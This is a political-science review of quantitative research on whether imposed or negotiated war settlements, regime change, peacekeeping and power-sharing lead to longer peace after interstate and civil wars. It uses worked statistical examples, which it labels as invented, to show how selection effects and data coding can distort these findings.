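Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover the periods of peace after all ceasefires in wars between states from 1914 to 2001. Unlike Fortna, they found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted.

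The wars they added may explain some of the difference. Modern peacekeeping, one of the provisions Fortna found useful, began only after the Second World War, so earlier agreements could not include it. *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* (Hashimoto 2017) explains that Lo and colleagues also corrected the records of which states were at war with each other during the two world wars. Wars between states are rare, so changes like these can alter an estimate a good deal.

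The proposal *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?* offers another reason to doubt that settlement terms have little effect. Researchers have mostly studied wars, which leaves out the many settlements that resolved a conflict before it became a war. If good terms keep the peace mostly by preventing wars, a sample of wars consists largely of cases in which good terms were missing or had already failed.

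### Replacing the loser's government

A victor can also choose the government that will carry out its terms. Lo and two colleagues found strong support for the idea that peace lasts longer after wars that end in foreign-imposed regime change. They also tested other explanations, including third-party intervention, the history of conflict between the two states and later changes in the balance of power. Dan Reiter, one of the three, wrote in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (E-International Relations, 2011) that regime change preserves peace more reliably than peacekeeping troops do.

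The effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. Hashimoto, another of the three, attributes the difference to what happens when leaders change. A puppet may want what its patron wants, but eventually either country gets new leaders, their interests diverge, and old disputes return. Two democracies can also quarrel, but their institutions make the quarrel easier to contain.

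One common way to model a fading effect is

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x+\gamma x\ln t}$$

where $t$ is the number of years of peace so far, $h_0(t)$ is the risk of renewed war without regime change, and $x$ is 1 if the victor replaced the government and 0 if it did not. The hazard ratio is then $e^{\beta+\gamma\ln t}$. With invented values for a puppet government of $\beta=-2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the ratio is 0.14 after one year, 0.43 after ten years and 0.96 after fifty. The puppet has almost stopped making a difference by then. A democracy whose effect did not fade would have a $\gamma$ of about zero, and its ratio would stay near 0.14.

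A defeated state can suffer badly at home even while it stays at peace with the victor. Reiter cites research on civil wars since 1920 which found that regime change after an interstate war made civil war eight times more likely. Reiter also observed in 2011 that Iraq and Afghanistan had plenty of problems but were not about to attack their neighbours. These findings may be connected, because a state that is fighting insurgents at home has fewer troops to send abroad. Some of the longer peace may therefore reflect the loser's weakness rather than acceptance of the new order.

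In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke (2016) reached a much less favourable conclusion, that regime change damages relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improves them. Their data covered 1816 to 2000 and included 95 successful overt regime changes and 57 covert attempts, 25 of them successful. They used statistical models to estimate whether each intervention changed the chance of a militarized dispute between the two states over the next five or ten years.

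According to Hashimoto's review of the article, installing a new leader without changing institutions led to more disputes, as did covert action of every type. Changing both leaders and institutions made no clear difference, whether or not the new institutions were democratic. Restoring a leader whom someone else had deposed led to fewer disputes.

Downes and O'Rourke (2018), in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*, explain the pattern by noting that imposed leaders answer to both a foreign patron and their own public. A leader who does what the patron wants may face a revolt at home, and one who does what the public wants may lose the patron's support or provoke it into intervening again. Rwanda helped install Laurent Kabila in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997. By the following year he had ordered Rwandan troops to leave, and the two countries were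 at war.

The resentment can last for decades, as it did in Iran. The United States backed the 1953 coup that removed Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh and strengthened the Shah. When revolutionaries overthrew the Shah in 1979, they were also hostile to his American backers.

Much of the disagreement with Lo and colleagues comes from the choice of comparison. Lo and colleagues made comparisons only among states that had just fought a war. Downes and O'Rourke compared interveners and their targets with a much wider set of countries, made up of neighbours and pairs that included a major power, most of which were at peace in any given year. They also included coups and covert operations outside wartime, and counted threats and displays of force as well as wars. The two teams roughly agree about puppets, since both found that replacing the leader alone is a poor way to secure lasting peace, but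 they differ more over democracy.

Hashimoto, who co-wrote the rival study and so is not a neutral reviewer, objects that Downes and O'Rourke had no list of failed overt attempts and, by stopping after ten years, could not detect a benefit that lasted longer. Hashimoto adds that countries that overthrow each other's governments were unusually hostile to begin with. Where the estimates did show additional conflict, the average increase was between half a percentage point and two points a year, which Hashimoto considers close to no effect. That seems a little too dismissive of the upper figure, because two extra points a year could add up to as much as 18 percentage points over a decade.

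In *Catastrophic Success*, a later and larger study, Downes (2021) examined two centuries of regime change and again found no reduction in conflict between interveners and targets. He also found more civil wars and more violent removals of leaders. Downes advises states to rely on diplomacy and other forms of influence in all but exceptional cases.

That evidence is probably more relevant to a government deciding whether to adopt regime change as a general policy. The comparison by Lo and colleagues is closer to the narrower choice a victor faces. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) also studies defeated states, and its findings on renewed conflict with the victor are in the same direction as those of Lo and colleagues.

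### Treaties and alliances

Studies that span two centuries combine very different kinds of settlement. Tanisha Fazal showed in *The Demise of Peace Treaties in Interstate War* (2013) that states once commonly ended wars with formal peace treaties but have largely stopped doing so since about 1950. Fazal attributes this change to the growth of the laws of war. In her account, signing a peace treaty amounts to admitting that there was a war, and therefore that those laws applied, and many governments want to avoid that liability.

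If Fazal is right, the lack of a treaty after a recent war is poor evidence that the parties remain unreconciled. Fazal's argument also implies that a negotiated settlement from 1860 may be a full treaty while one from 1990 may be little more than a ceasefire, so an average across the whole period might describe neither well.

*From conflict to cooperation*, a recent doctoral dissertation, gives some support to negotiation. It combines dispute records with data on alliances and uses Cox models, which estimate hazard ratios without assuming how the underlying risk changes over time. Alliances tended to be more stable after imposed settlements, but when former enemies allied with each other, negotiated settlements did better at preventing renewed conflict.

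An alliance gives former enemies a continuing reason to cooperate, and a loser that helped write the terms may accept that cooperation more easily. Enemies that negotiate and then become allies may also have had better relations from the start, so the settlement may explain only part of why peace lasted.

The studies differ in what they count as a case, and only some of them compare imposed with negotiated terms directly:

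| Study | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Maoz | Random sample of serious disputes, 1816–1976 | More stability after decisive victories and imposed settlements, but winners often start later disputes |
| Werner | Peace after wars between states, 1816–1992 | Changes in relative power matter most |
| Senese and Quackenbush | About 2,500 dispute settlements, 1816–1992 | Longer peace after imposed settlements |
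| Quackenbush and Venteicher | 2,973 disputes between pairs of states, 1816–2001 | Imposed settlements most stable; military outcome not significant |
| Peterson and Quackenbush | Pairs of former opponents, 1885–2000 | Trade goes with longer peace only after imposed settlements |
| Fortna | Ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 | Stronger agreements go with longer peace |
| Werner and Yuen | Ceasefires between warring states | More failures after third-party pressure; longer peace after consistent battle outcomes |
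| Lo and colleagues | Ceasefires in wars between states, 1914–2001 | Longer peace after regime change, though the effect of puppets fades; agreement strength has almost no effect |
| Fazal | Wars between states since the nineteenth century | Formal peace treaties have become rare since about 1950 |
| Downes and O'Rourke | Overt and covert regime changes, 1816–2000 | Relations get worse more often than they improve |
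| Pechenkina | Ceasefires, 1914–2001 | Longer peace after military pressure from outsiders, shorter after diplomatic pressure |
| Downes | Regime changes over two centuries | No reduction in conflict between intervener and target |
| *From conflict to cooperation* | Disputes and later alliances | Negotiated settlements prevent renewed conflict better when former enemies become allies |

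## Why the statistical comparison may mislead

A victor usually dictates terms when it could easily win again and negotiates when it could not. The strength that lets it dictate terms may also keep the peace, whatever the treaty contains. If so, peace would last longer after imposed settlements even if dictating the terms had no effect on peace or harmed it.

### Strong victors and their terms

Imagine 200 settlements, half between states of very unequal strength and half between rough equals. Most of the settlements between unequal states are imposed, and most of those between equals are negotiated. The invented figures below show how many settlements were followed by renewed fighting within twenty years.

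| | Imposed terms | Negotiated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Very unequal pairs | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Roughly equal pairs | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| All pairs | 24 of 100 (24%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Imposed terms do worse than negotiated ones among both unequal and equal pairs, but much better overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80 of the 100 imposed settlements come from unequal pairs, which seldom fight again under either kind of terms.

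The same imbalance can also make the type of settlement appear to affect the risk of renewed fighting when it doesn't. Suppose the risk were 10 percent for every unequal pair and 50 percent for every equal pair, whether the terms were imposed or negotiated. Fighting would then resume after 18 percent of imposed settlements and 42 percent of negotiated ones, and a researcher who ignored the power gap would conclude that imposing terms more than halves the risk.

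Let $Y$ be 1 if fighting resumes and 0 if it does not, and let $Y_N$ be what would have happened to the same pair under negotiated terms. The difference a researcher sees then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y\mid \text{imp}]-E[Y_N\mid \text{imp}]}_{\text{effect of imposing}}+\underbrace{E[Y_N\mid \text{imp}]-E[Y\mid \text{neg}]}_{\text{selection effect}}$$

If the pairs in each row of the table are otherwise alike, negotiated terms would have failed in 17 of the 100 cases that got imposed ones (8 of the 80 unequal pairs and 9 of the 20 equal ones). Imposing terms therefore raised the risk of failure by 7 percentage points, while selection lowered it by 21. The researcher sees only the net result, an apparent benefit of 14 points, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the imposed cases if the victor had negotiated.

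It is less clear how closely real disputes resemble this example. Researchers often control for relative capabilities, but national statistics such as troop numbers and steel production don't show which side's army holds the disputed territory. Maoz and colleagues also found that a larger gap in capabilities did not significantly raise the chance of an imposed settlement rather than none, which counts somewhat against the selection explanation. But that finding has the same limitation, and the comparison that matters here is between imposed and negotiated settlements.

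Quackenbush and Venteicher found that military outcomes had no significant effect on how long peace lasted, which is probably better evidence that terms matter. If strength alone kept the peace, decisive victories should predict long peace too. But their analysis of why some disputes end in imposed terms and others in negotiated ones is only preliminary, and without a good explanation it is hard to know which differences to control for.

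Power is probably not the only such difference. In *Disaggregating peace*, Sullivan and Gartner built a model of how disputes end that centres on selection effects, and tested it on disputes since 1816. They found that disputes started by democracies were less likely to escalate to violence. If democracies also keep the peace better afterwards, some of the apparent effect of a settlement is due to the kind of government that signed it.

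Selection can also make imposed terms look worse than they are. If regime change happens mostly between unusually hostile states, as Hashimoto argues, a simple comparison counts the effects of that earlier hostility as effects of the intervention. For imposed settlements in general, the victor's strength and the depth of the hostility bias the comparison in opposite directions, so one can't correct the published estimates by assuming they are all too favourable.

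### Peacekeepers and difficult ceasefires

Fortna's 2004 article on peacekeeping between states shows how large selection effects can be. Once Fortna controlled for other differences between the cases, peacekeeping cut the risk of another war by more than 85 percent (a hazard ratio below 0.15). Without those controls, peacekeeping appears to raise the risk, because war resumed after 18 of the 34 ceasefires with peacekeepers (53 percent) and after only 3 of the 14 without them (21 percent).

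The raw figures on peacekeeping hide its benefit because peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. Selection may mostly have the opposite effect on the figures for imposed settlements, making them look better than they are, if victors dictate terms where peace is easiest to keep. The peacekeeping data show that such a distortion can be big enough to reverse a conclusion.

Controls remove only the differences that a researcher has measured. If peacekeepers went to the ceasefires between the most bitter enemies, and no variable measured that bitterness, even the corrected estimate would understate the peacekeepers' effect. The estimate would overstate their effect if they went only where both governments privately wanted peace.

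A two-stage model can in principle account for unmeasured differences between ceasefires. The first stage predicts which ceasefires get peacekeepers, and the second uses that prediction to estimate the peacekeepers' effect on how long peace lasts. The first stage needs an instrument, a variable that affects whether peacekeepers arrive but has no other influence on how long peace lasts. Fortna could not use such a model because no suitable instrument was available. Almost anything that makes outsiders more willing to send troops, such as the destruction in the last war or the interests of the great powers, could also affect the chance of another war.

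The same table of results shows that 48 ceasefires provide little information about some questions. It gives a hazard ratio of 355 for wars that ended in a tie. If that ratio were accurate, and a more decisive ending carried a 1 percent yearly risk of renewed war, a tie would be followed by another war in less than four months on average.

The standard error on that ratio is 918. If Fortna's software calculated it in the usual way, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 918/355, or 2.59, and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

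$$e^{\ln 355\,\pm\,1.96\times 2.59}$$

That interval runs from about 2 to about 56,000. It excludes 1, so the estimate is statistically significant, and it is reasonable to say that peace was more fragile after ties. But the interval is so wide that we can't say how much more fragile.

Only three of the 48 cases ended with the loser's elimination or with a government that the victor imposed. These are the most complete impositions, and if one of them had turned out differently, their failure rate would change by 33 percentage points. Lo and colleagues had more such cases because their data began in 1914, which is one reason to give their results on regime change more weight than what this table implies.

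### Talks that settle nothing

Larger samples do not help if the labels are poor. *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?* argues that researchers record whether a settlement was negotiated rather than whether it resolved the dispute. The same criticism applies to work on rivalry, territorial conflict and bargaining, which has relied on the same two-way division between imposed and negotiated settlements, according to the abstract of the project's grant on Grantome, a database of research grants.

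The problem is probably worse for negotiated settlements than for imposed ones, because a victor that dictates terms normally addresses the issue it fought over, whereas negotiators can leave it open.

Suppose fighting resumes after 25 percent of imposed settlements. Suppose also that it resumes after 15 percent of the negotiated settlements that resolve the issue and 55 percent of those that do not, and that the two kinds are equally common. Negotiated settlements then fail 35 percent of the time on average and look worse than imposed ones, although a negotiated agreement that resolves the issue is the safest ending of all. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet shown that the real ones look like this.)

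Gibler and Miller make a better test possible by coding separately whether the parties met in person for talks and whether the agreement mentions the disputed issue at all. They also record whether the parties only reaffirmed good relations, promised future agreements, or accepted later arbitration. An agreement can mention an issue without coming close to resolving it, so a researcher would have to combine these codes with the ones for territory, compensation and policy changes.

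Better labels would still leave a selection problem. Governments that resolve a border dispute may have had better relations beforehand than those that only stopped fighting, and their later peace may owe as much to those relations as to the agreement. A study that found long peace after resolved disputes would therefore need the same controls for prior hostility and power as a study of imposed terms.

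The proposal's other objection, that researchers have mostly studied wars, applies more to the ceasefire studies than to those by Quackenbush and his co-authors, which included disputes of every size, although including them all creates other problems.

### What counts as a failure of peace

If the loser gets the terms changed through diplomacy alone, as Japan eventually did with its unequal treaties, the dispute records show only peace. The comparison then counts the later years of that peace toward the imposed settlement, even though by then the two sides are living under terms they negotiated.

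A competing-risks model can keep these two endings apart. It follows each settlement until something ends its terms, and estimates one hazard for fighting, $\lambda_F$, and another for peaceful revision, $\lambda_R$. If both are constant, the chance that fighting has ended the terms by year $t$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F+\lambda_R}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda_F+\lambda_R)t}\right)$$

Suppose imposed terms face a yearly hazard of 1 percent from fighting and 4 percent from peaceful revision, and negotiated terms face 2 percent and 1 percent. After thirty years, fighting would have ended about 16 percent of the imposed settlements and 40 percent of the negotiated ones. But 22 percent of the imposed settlements would still have their original terms, compared with 41 percent of the negotiated ones. On these figures, a victor that cares mainly about avoiding war would favor imposing terms, while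 one that cares mainly about keeping a province would favor negotiating them.

*Evaluating Conflict Dynamics* also uses a multistate model, which follows territorial disputes as they move from one stage to the next. Democracy's effect on the resolution of a dispute differed between stages, though the differences disappeared over time. Researchers could model settlements in the same way, with separate stages for quiet acceptance, diplomatic challenge and renewed threats. They would first have to record the diplomatic challenges, which would take much more work than fitting the model.

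The data also miss conflict that continues after a state ceases to exist. After Japan annexed Korea in 1910, no Korean government remained that could start a dispute with Japan, and the mass protests of 1919 were not a conflict between states. Survival analysis can treat such a pair as censored, but this assumes that pairs that leave the data would have faced the same risk as similar pairs that stay, which is plainly untrue of an annexed country. Gibler and Miller have a code for endings in which a state leaves the international system, so researchers can at least identify these cases and test how much the results depend on them.

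Most of the disputes in the records are minor, and some hardly resemble a contest between governments over terms. In *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, Gibler and Little found that the records combine military actions between states with cases in which a state acts against private citizens and their government protests, as can happen when a coast guard seizes a foreign fishing boat. The two kinds of dispute have different causes, and Gibler and Little show that mixing them biases most analyses of conflict.

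A dispute over a seized boat may end when the coast guard releases it, and another seizure two years later could count as a failure of peace. Neither event is much evidence of whether a defeated country will accept the loss of a province. Including hundreds of such small disputes makes the estimates look precise, but they may not measure how long peace lasts after a country loses a war.

Some of the entries should probably not be there. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, recommend removing 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total, from version 4.01 of the records. They found no militarized incident in some of these, and they recommend merging others with an overlapping dispute over the same issue between the same states. The duplicates matter a great deal for peace duration, because one long dispute recorded as two will look like a settlement that failed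 almost immediately.

The revisions affected more than 72 percent of the data. Random errors in the settlement labels would usually make imposed and negotiated settlements look more alike than they are, so the true difference could be larger than the published one. But there is no strong reason to think the errors are random. For instance, a coder may find it easier to recognize an imposed settlement when the peace that followed was famous.

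Changing how conflicts are defined can weaken a statistical result. *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* repeated an earlier analysis of civil wars with a broader definition of conflict and a stricter rule for when a conflict had ended. Provisions for territorial autonomy had seemed important for stability, but they became much weaker predictors of it in the new analysis. No comparable re-analysis has settled how much the advantage of imposed settlements in wars between states depends on such choices.

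The meaning of the labels may also have changed over two centuries, partly because formal peace treaties have become rare and partly because wars have taken a different form. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, describes a decline in conquests and changes to state boundaries, while wars increasingly take the form of a fait accompli, in which one state seizes what it wants, often without legal recognition for the result. A state that might have signed away a province in the nineteenth century may now refuse to sign anything, and a coder could reasonably record the case as "no settlement". If coerced outcomes have moved from the "imposed" category to "no settlement" in this way, comparing the two categories partly means comparing two periods.

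### Separating terms from power

The evidence still suggests that dictated terms do not usually bring a quick return to fighting. If losers generally revolted against such terms as soon as they could, even these flawed dispute studies would probably not have found that peace lasts longer after imposed settlements. Werner's finding that peace fails when relative power changes also seems fairly robust, since it concerns what happens after the terms are in place. But a government that has already decided to fight may arm first, in which case the decision to fight caused the shift in power.

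There is much less support for the claim that a victor would get a longer peace by dictating terms than by negotiating from the same position of strength. Testing this claim requires cases in which power was similar but the terms differed, and each way of finding them has problems.

An instrumental variable would have to affect whether a victor dictates or bargains without affecting later peace in any other way. The death of a wartime leader just before the peace talks could fail this test, even though it is largely a matter of chance, because the successor may also run foreign policy differently for the next ten years. Hashimoto lists the arrival and departure of policymakers, with their different interests and levels of resolve, among the unmeasured factors that can distort estimates of regime change.

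Matching needs no instrument. The researcher pairs each imposed settlement with a negotiated one that followed a similar war between similarly unequal states, and discards cases with no close match. Pechenkina's comparison of ceasefires with and without outside pressure used roughly this method. Matching makes the result depend less on the form of the statistical model, but as Hashimoto notes, it doesn't correct for unmeasured differences. Those differences may be large, since the control variables in the study by Downes and O'Rourke predicted conflict poorly, with a measure of fit generally below 0.2.

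Matching also fails if power almost completely determines the terms, because few similar wars will then have ended on different terms. *Forecasting Peace Agreement Content* (2026) tests how well events during a conflict predict what the eventual agreement contains. It covers insurgencies, but the same test for wars between states would be useful here. If the course of the fighting predicted nearly all the terms, the historical record could provide little evidence about what different terms would have done.

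Researchers can also compare the same two states at different times, which rules out the effects of anything about the pair that never changes, such as geography. But this method drops pairs that never had a dispute, which removed about 70 percent of the observations in the study by Downes and O'Rourke. It also cannot account for things that do change, such as a new government or military doctrine.

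Even with perfectly matched cases, a researcher must choose when to measure the balance of power. A treaty that disarms the loser changes that balance, so controlling for relative power in the years after signing removes part of the treaty's effect. The controls should describe the two sides just before the settlement. To learn whether dictated terms prolong peace in any way other than by weakening the loser, the researcher would then have to compare dictated and negotiated settlements with similar disarmament clauses.

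Close comparisons of a few cases can isolate the effect of the terms better than a large dataset can. A historian might find a victor that dictated terms to one defeated enemy and, a few years later, negotiated with another of similar strength. The historian could then trace whether each loser's government changed course because of the terms, because its army recovered, or for some unrelated reason. The historian can also see peaceful revisions of the terms, which are missing from the dispute records. But two cases always differ in more than one way, and the historian has to decide which difference mattered by judgment, without a standard error to rely on.

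## Victory and negotiated settlement in civil wars

Researchers can compare many more endings of civil wars than of wars between states. Mason (2007), in *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War*, cites a count of 108 civil wars and 23 wars between states from 1945 to 1997. Most studies have found that peace breaks down more often after negotiated settlements of civil wars than after victories. These studies compare settlements with victories rather than with imposed terms. This difference matters less in civil wars than in wars between states, because whoever wins a civil war usually controls the government and can decide the terms.

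### How often peace breaks down

The political scientist Harrison Wagner argued that a negotiated settlement leaves each side able to go back to war, while victory destroys the loser's organization. Licklider (1995) tested this on 91 civil wars since 1945. Settlements broke down more often than victories, but only in wars over identity, such as those between ethnic or religious groups.

Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, studied wars that began after 1940 and killed at least 1,000 people a year in battle on average:

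| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 (17%) |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 (6%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 (31%) |

War resumed after 12 percent of all victories. After controlling for deaths and for whether the war was about identity or territory, Toft found that victory lowered the chance of another war by 24 percentage points compared with all other endings, and that a negotiated settlement raised it by 27.

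These estimates rest on few cases. If two of the five failed settlements had held, settlements would have failed 13 percent of the time, about as often as victories. Most of victory's advantage comes from rebel wins, and government victories alone had no statistically significant advantage.

Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, used survival analysis on 205 periods of peace that began between 1990 and 2013, including those that followed conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year. At any given moment, peace was nearly three times as likely to break down after a settlement as after a victory (hazard ratio 2.76). The ratio was 4.08 when fighting had died down without a victory or an agreement.

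Their "settlements" include ceasefires, which stop the fighting without resolving the dispute. Counted separately, ceasefires have a ratio of 3.61 and full peace agreements a ratio of 2.07, though the difference is only weakly significant. Some of the apparent weakness of negotiation may therefore come from agreements that were never meant to settle the dispute.

Caplan and Hoeffler's result also depends on which cases are in the sample. When they restricted it to the roughly 130 periods of peace with data on ethnicity, the advantage of victory was no longer significant. Toft found that rebel victories were the most stable, but Caplan and Hoeffler found some evidence that peace lasts longer after government victories. Their sample had only nine rebel victories, and only two of the rebel victories in Toft's failed, so it is hard to say much about which side's victory is safer.

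In Caplan and Hoeffler's data, peace breaks down within twelve years in about half of all cases, a much higher failure rate than in Toft's data. One reason is that Caplan and Hoeffler include smaller conflicts. Another is that Toft treats a war as over only after five years without violence, so a settlement that collapsed after two years would not count as a recurrence of war.

More recent studies are more favorable to negotiated settlements. Gromes and Ranft, in *Preventing Civil War Recurrence* (2021), found that peace agreements were just as strongly related to lasting peace as military victories were. Quinn and Sharif, in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories* (2022), found that three out of four comprehensive peace agreements kept the peace among those who signed. That figure excludes fighting with groups that did not sign. Colombia's 2016 agreement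 with the FARC rebels, for example, did not end the government's war with a smaller group, the ELN. Caplan and Hoeffler's data end before that agreement and the Taliban's 2021 victory in Afghanistan.

Victories also tend to end shorter wars than settlements do. Kreutz (2015), in *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, examined 357 conflict endings between 1946 and 2012. Peace lasted at least ten years after 61 percent of victories and 48 percent of peace agreements. But the conflicts that ended in victory had lasted about six months on average, and those that ended in agreements almost five years. Only nine victories came after five or more years of fighting.

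This looks like a serious selection effect, though neither Toft nor Caplan and Hoeffler found that a war's length had a significant effect on whether it recurred. It matters more for a government's options, because one that has been fighting rebels for ten years probably can't choose a quick victory instead of talks.

### Why victory might keep the peace

In his 1999 article "Give War a Chance", the military strategist Edward Luttwak concluded from arguments like Wagner's that it is better to let the two sides fight until one wins or both are exhausted. He argued that outside mediators mostly give them time to rest and rearm.

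If victory keeps the peace by destroying the loser's army, peace should depend heavily on whether the loser still has one. Gromes tested this in *How Can Sustainable Peace Be Achieved?* by recording whether each party had kept separate forces or still controlled territory. Another war was more likely when a party had done either, but far from certain. Kreutz found that peace after a victory was often stable even when the losers kept a militia. Kreutz also found that new rebellions were more common after victories than after peace agreements. This may be because breaking up a rebel army doesn't necessarily remove the reasons people joined it.

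Toft points out that the loss of an army also can't explain why peace would last longer after rebel victories than after government ones, since the loser is beaten in both cases. Toft argues that lasting peace requires both benefits for those who keep it and a credible threat of harm to those who break it. A victorious government still has its army but has little need to offer its opponents anything. Victorious rebels also have an army, but they need support at home and recognition abroad, which gives them a reason to share some of the benefits of power.

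Uganda is Toft's main example. After Yoweri Museveni's rebels won in 1986, they gave government posts to leaders of rival parties and absorbed soldiers from the armies they had fought. They also set up elected councils down to the village level. But Museveni kept other parties from competing until 2005, and an insurgency continued in the north for years.

Negotiated settlements usually offer benefits such as elections and money for former fighters, but they often lack a threat of punishment for breaking the agreement. Toft therefore recommends putting much more effort into rebuilding the army and police as part of these agreements, as negotiators did in El Salvador, where the peace held. Toft wants stronger settlements and explicitly stops short of Luttwak's advice to let wars run on.

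A related idea is that terms should match military strength, as in Powell's bargaining model. Gromes found in *Sustaining Peace After Civil War* that mismatches between the two sides' political gains and their relative power partly explain why civil wars recur. But the results did not settle whether victory or compromise is better.

### The disarmament problem

Settlements may also fail because they require both sides to disarm, which creates an especially dangerous form of the commitment problem. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that enemies in a civil war can often agree on how to divide power but can't safely carry out the agreement. A country with one government eventually needs one army, so each side has to give up its own forces before it has any reason to trust the new state's police and courts.

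Suppose a rebel group values a share in government at $S$, continued war at $W$, and an attack after it has disarmed at $L$. If it thinks the government will cheat with probability $q$, it should disarm only if

$$q<\frac{S-W}{S-L}$$

Let $S$ be 0.5 and $W$ be 0.4. An attack on a disarmed group could mean massacre, so let $L$ be −2. The group should then refuse to disarm if the risk of cheating is above 4 percent. A state that keeps its army after signing a treaty has much less to lose from betrayal. If its $L$ is 0.3, it can accept any risk up to 50 percent. (The values are invented, but they show why Walter thinks even a plan that is 95 percent safe may be unacceptable.)

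Disarming in stages does not solve this problem. At some point one more step leaves a group unable to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. Quinn and Sharif's data are consistent with this account. In wars over control of the central government, signatories who went back to fighting most often did so within a year of signing.

Walter's solution is for an outside power to protect both sides during the transition. Of 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, 17 had serious negotiations. All six settlements with an outside guarantee lasted at least five years. Only two of the other eleven negotiations, in Colombia and Yemen, produced a settlement that lasted that long. The rivals in those two countries did not have to merge two organized partisan armies. Her later book, *Committing to Peace*, covers the years to 1992 and reports a similar pattern.

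The agreement that ended white minority rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows what such protection can involve. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, said during the war that he would rather control the army and let the other side have every seat in parliament than the reverse. The rebels signed in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. Many of the camps where rebel fighters assembled were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so the fighters could flee if attacked. White settlers could keep British citizenship, so they could escape too. In terms of the formula, the troops reduced the chance of cheating, and the escape routes reduced the harm it would do.

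The perfect record of guaranteed settlements is weaker evidence for guarantees than it appears, because outsiders may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to hold, and five years is a short time to test whether peace lasts. Walter counts Sudan's 1972 settlement as a success, but war resumed there in 1983, and Toft counts Sudan among the failures. Some guarantees were also close to occupations. Syria sent 30,000 troops to Lebanon in 1976, and Walter acknowledges that involvement on this scale makes it harder to distinguish terms the parties negotiated from terms an outsider imposed.

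### Peacekeepers and shared power

Later evidence on peacekeeping supports a weaker version of Walter's argument. Caplan and Hoeffler found no significant benefit from United Nations peacekeeping across all kinds of endings, but they did find one after settlements. Without peacekeepers, settlements had a hazard ratio of 2.67 compared with victories. Peacekeepers multiplied that by 0.21, giving

$$2.67\times 0.21\approx 0.56$$

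On this estimate, a settlement with peacekeepers was about 44 percent less likely than a victory to break down at any given moment. That would reverse the usual finding, but only 20 of the settlements had peacekeepers, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

The details fit Walter's account quite well. Missions with a mandate to disarm fighters and return them to civilian life cut the risk by 69 percent. In Burundi, foreign troops protected politicians who came back from exile to join the new government, and Caplan and Hoeffler doubt that the political transition would have happened without this protection.

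Terms that share power can also make each side less dependent on outsiders. Sudan's 1972 agreement had only a weak guarantee, a personal promise by the emperor of Ethiopia, but it gave the south its own regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Walter found that vague settlements needed stronger guarantees than those with detailed provisions like these.

Caplan and Hoeffler cite a study by Hartzell and Hoddie in which settlements that promised power-sharing lasted longer, and one by Philip Martin in which sharing territory and military posts worked better than pacts among leaders. Caplan and Hoeffler's own data showed no benefit from regional autonomy, so it remains unclear which kinds of power-sharing help.

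A victor can also share power. Kreutz found that when former rebels joined the government after a military defeat, peace lasted at least five years in 22 of 30 cases (73 percent), compared with 18 of 24 (75 percent) when they joined under a peace agreement. This suggests that including former rebels in government may matter as much as how the war ended. But victors probably offer posts mainly to enemies they expect to keep the peace.

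### The human costs of victory

A country can count as peaceful in these studies even while its government kills large numbers of people. Caplan and Hoeffler's data include a conflict only if the government faces an organized armed opposition. The 1972 purges in Burundi did not meet that definition, although many analysts consider them an important part of the country's cycle of violence.

In identity wars, victory seemed to make renewed fighting less likely, but Licklider found that it was also more likely than a negotiated settlement to be followed by genocide. Some of the peace after victory may exist because the losing group can no longer resist.

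The evidence on deaths during the war itself is less clear. Mason cites Hartzell's figures, which show an average of about 171,000 battle deaths in wars that ended in victory and 87,000 in wars that ended in negotiated settlements. Toft found no significant difference in battle deaths, but more total deaths per head of population in the wars that ended in settlements. This doesn't show that negotiating leads to more deaths, because those wars had also lasted more than twice as long and many of the deaths must have come before anyone reached an agreement.

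Toft also compared political freedom before and after the wars, on a scale from −10 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic). Countries became one or two points more repressive after government victories and somewhat less repressive after rebel ones. After negotiated settlements they gained nearly five points at first, but twenty years later they were almost six points below where they had been when the war began. The twenty-year result rests on only a handful of settlements, because two-thirds dated from the 1990s and the data ended in 2002. With more cases, it would be a strong argument against negotiation.

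Peter Wallensteen's stricter standard of "quality peace", described earlier, takes these costs into account. In *Quality Peace* (2015), he applies it to civil wars as well as wars between states. It requires, among other things, that the losing party keep its dignity. A victor could meet that standard, but Wallensteen finds that negotiated settlements do better, which suggests that victors often don't.

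### Rivals who can stay apart

States that make peace can usually keep their armies and stay behind their own borders. They can also build defences and find allies in case the other side cheats. Walter notes that even states that surrender unconditionally rarely have to disarm as completely as the parties to a civil war. This may help explain why 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20 percent of civil wars.

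The high failure rate of civil-war settlements is therefore a poor guide to how well negotiated terms between states would hold. Victory may also be less likely to bring lasting peace between states than within them, because a rebel army that loses may cease to exist, while a defeated state usually still has a government, a tax system and a population from which to raise another army.

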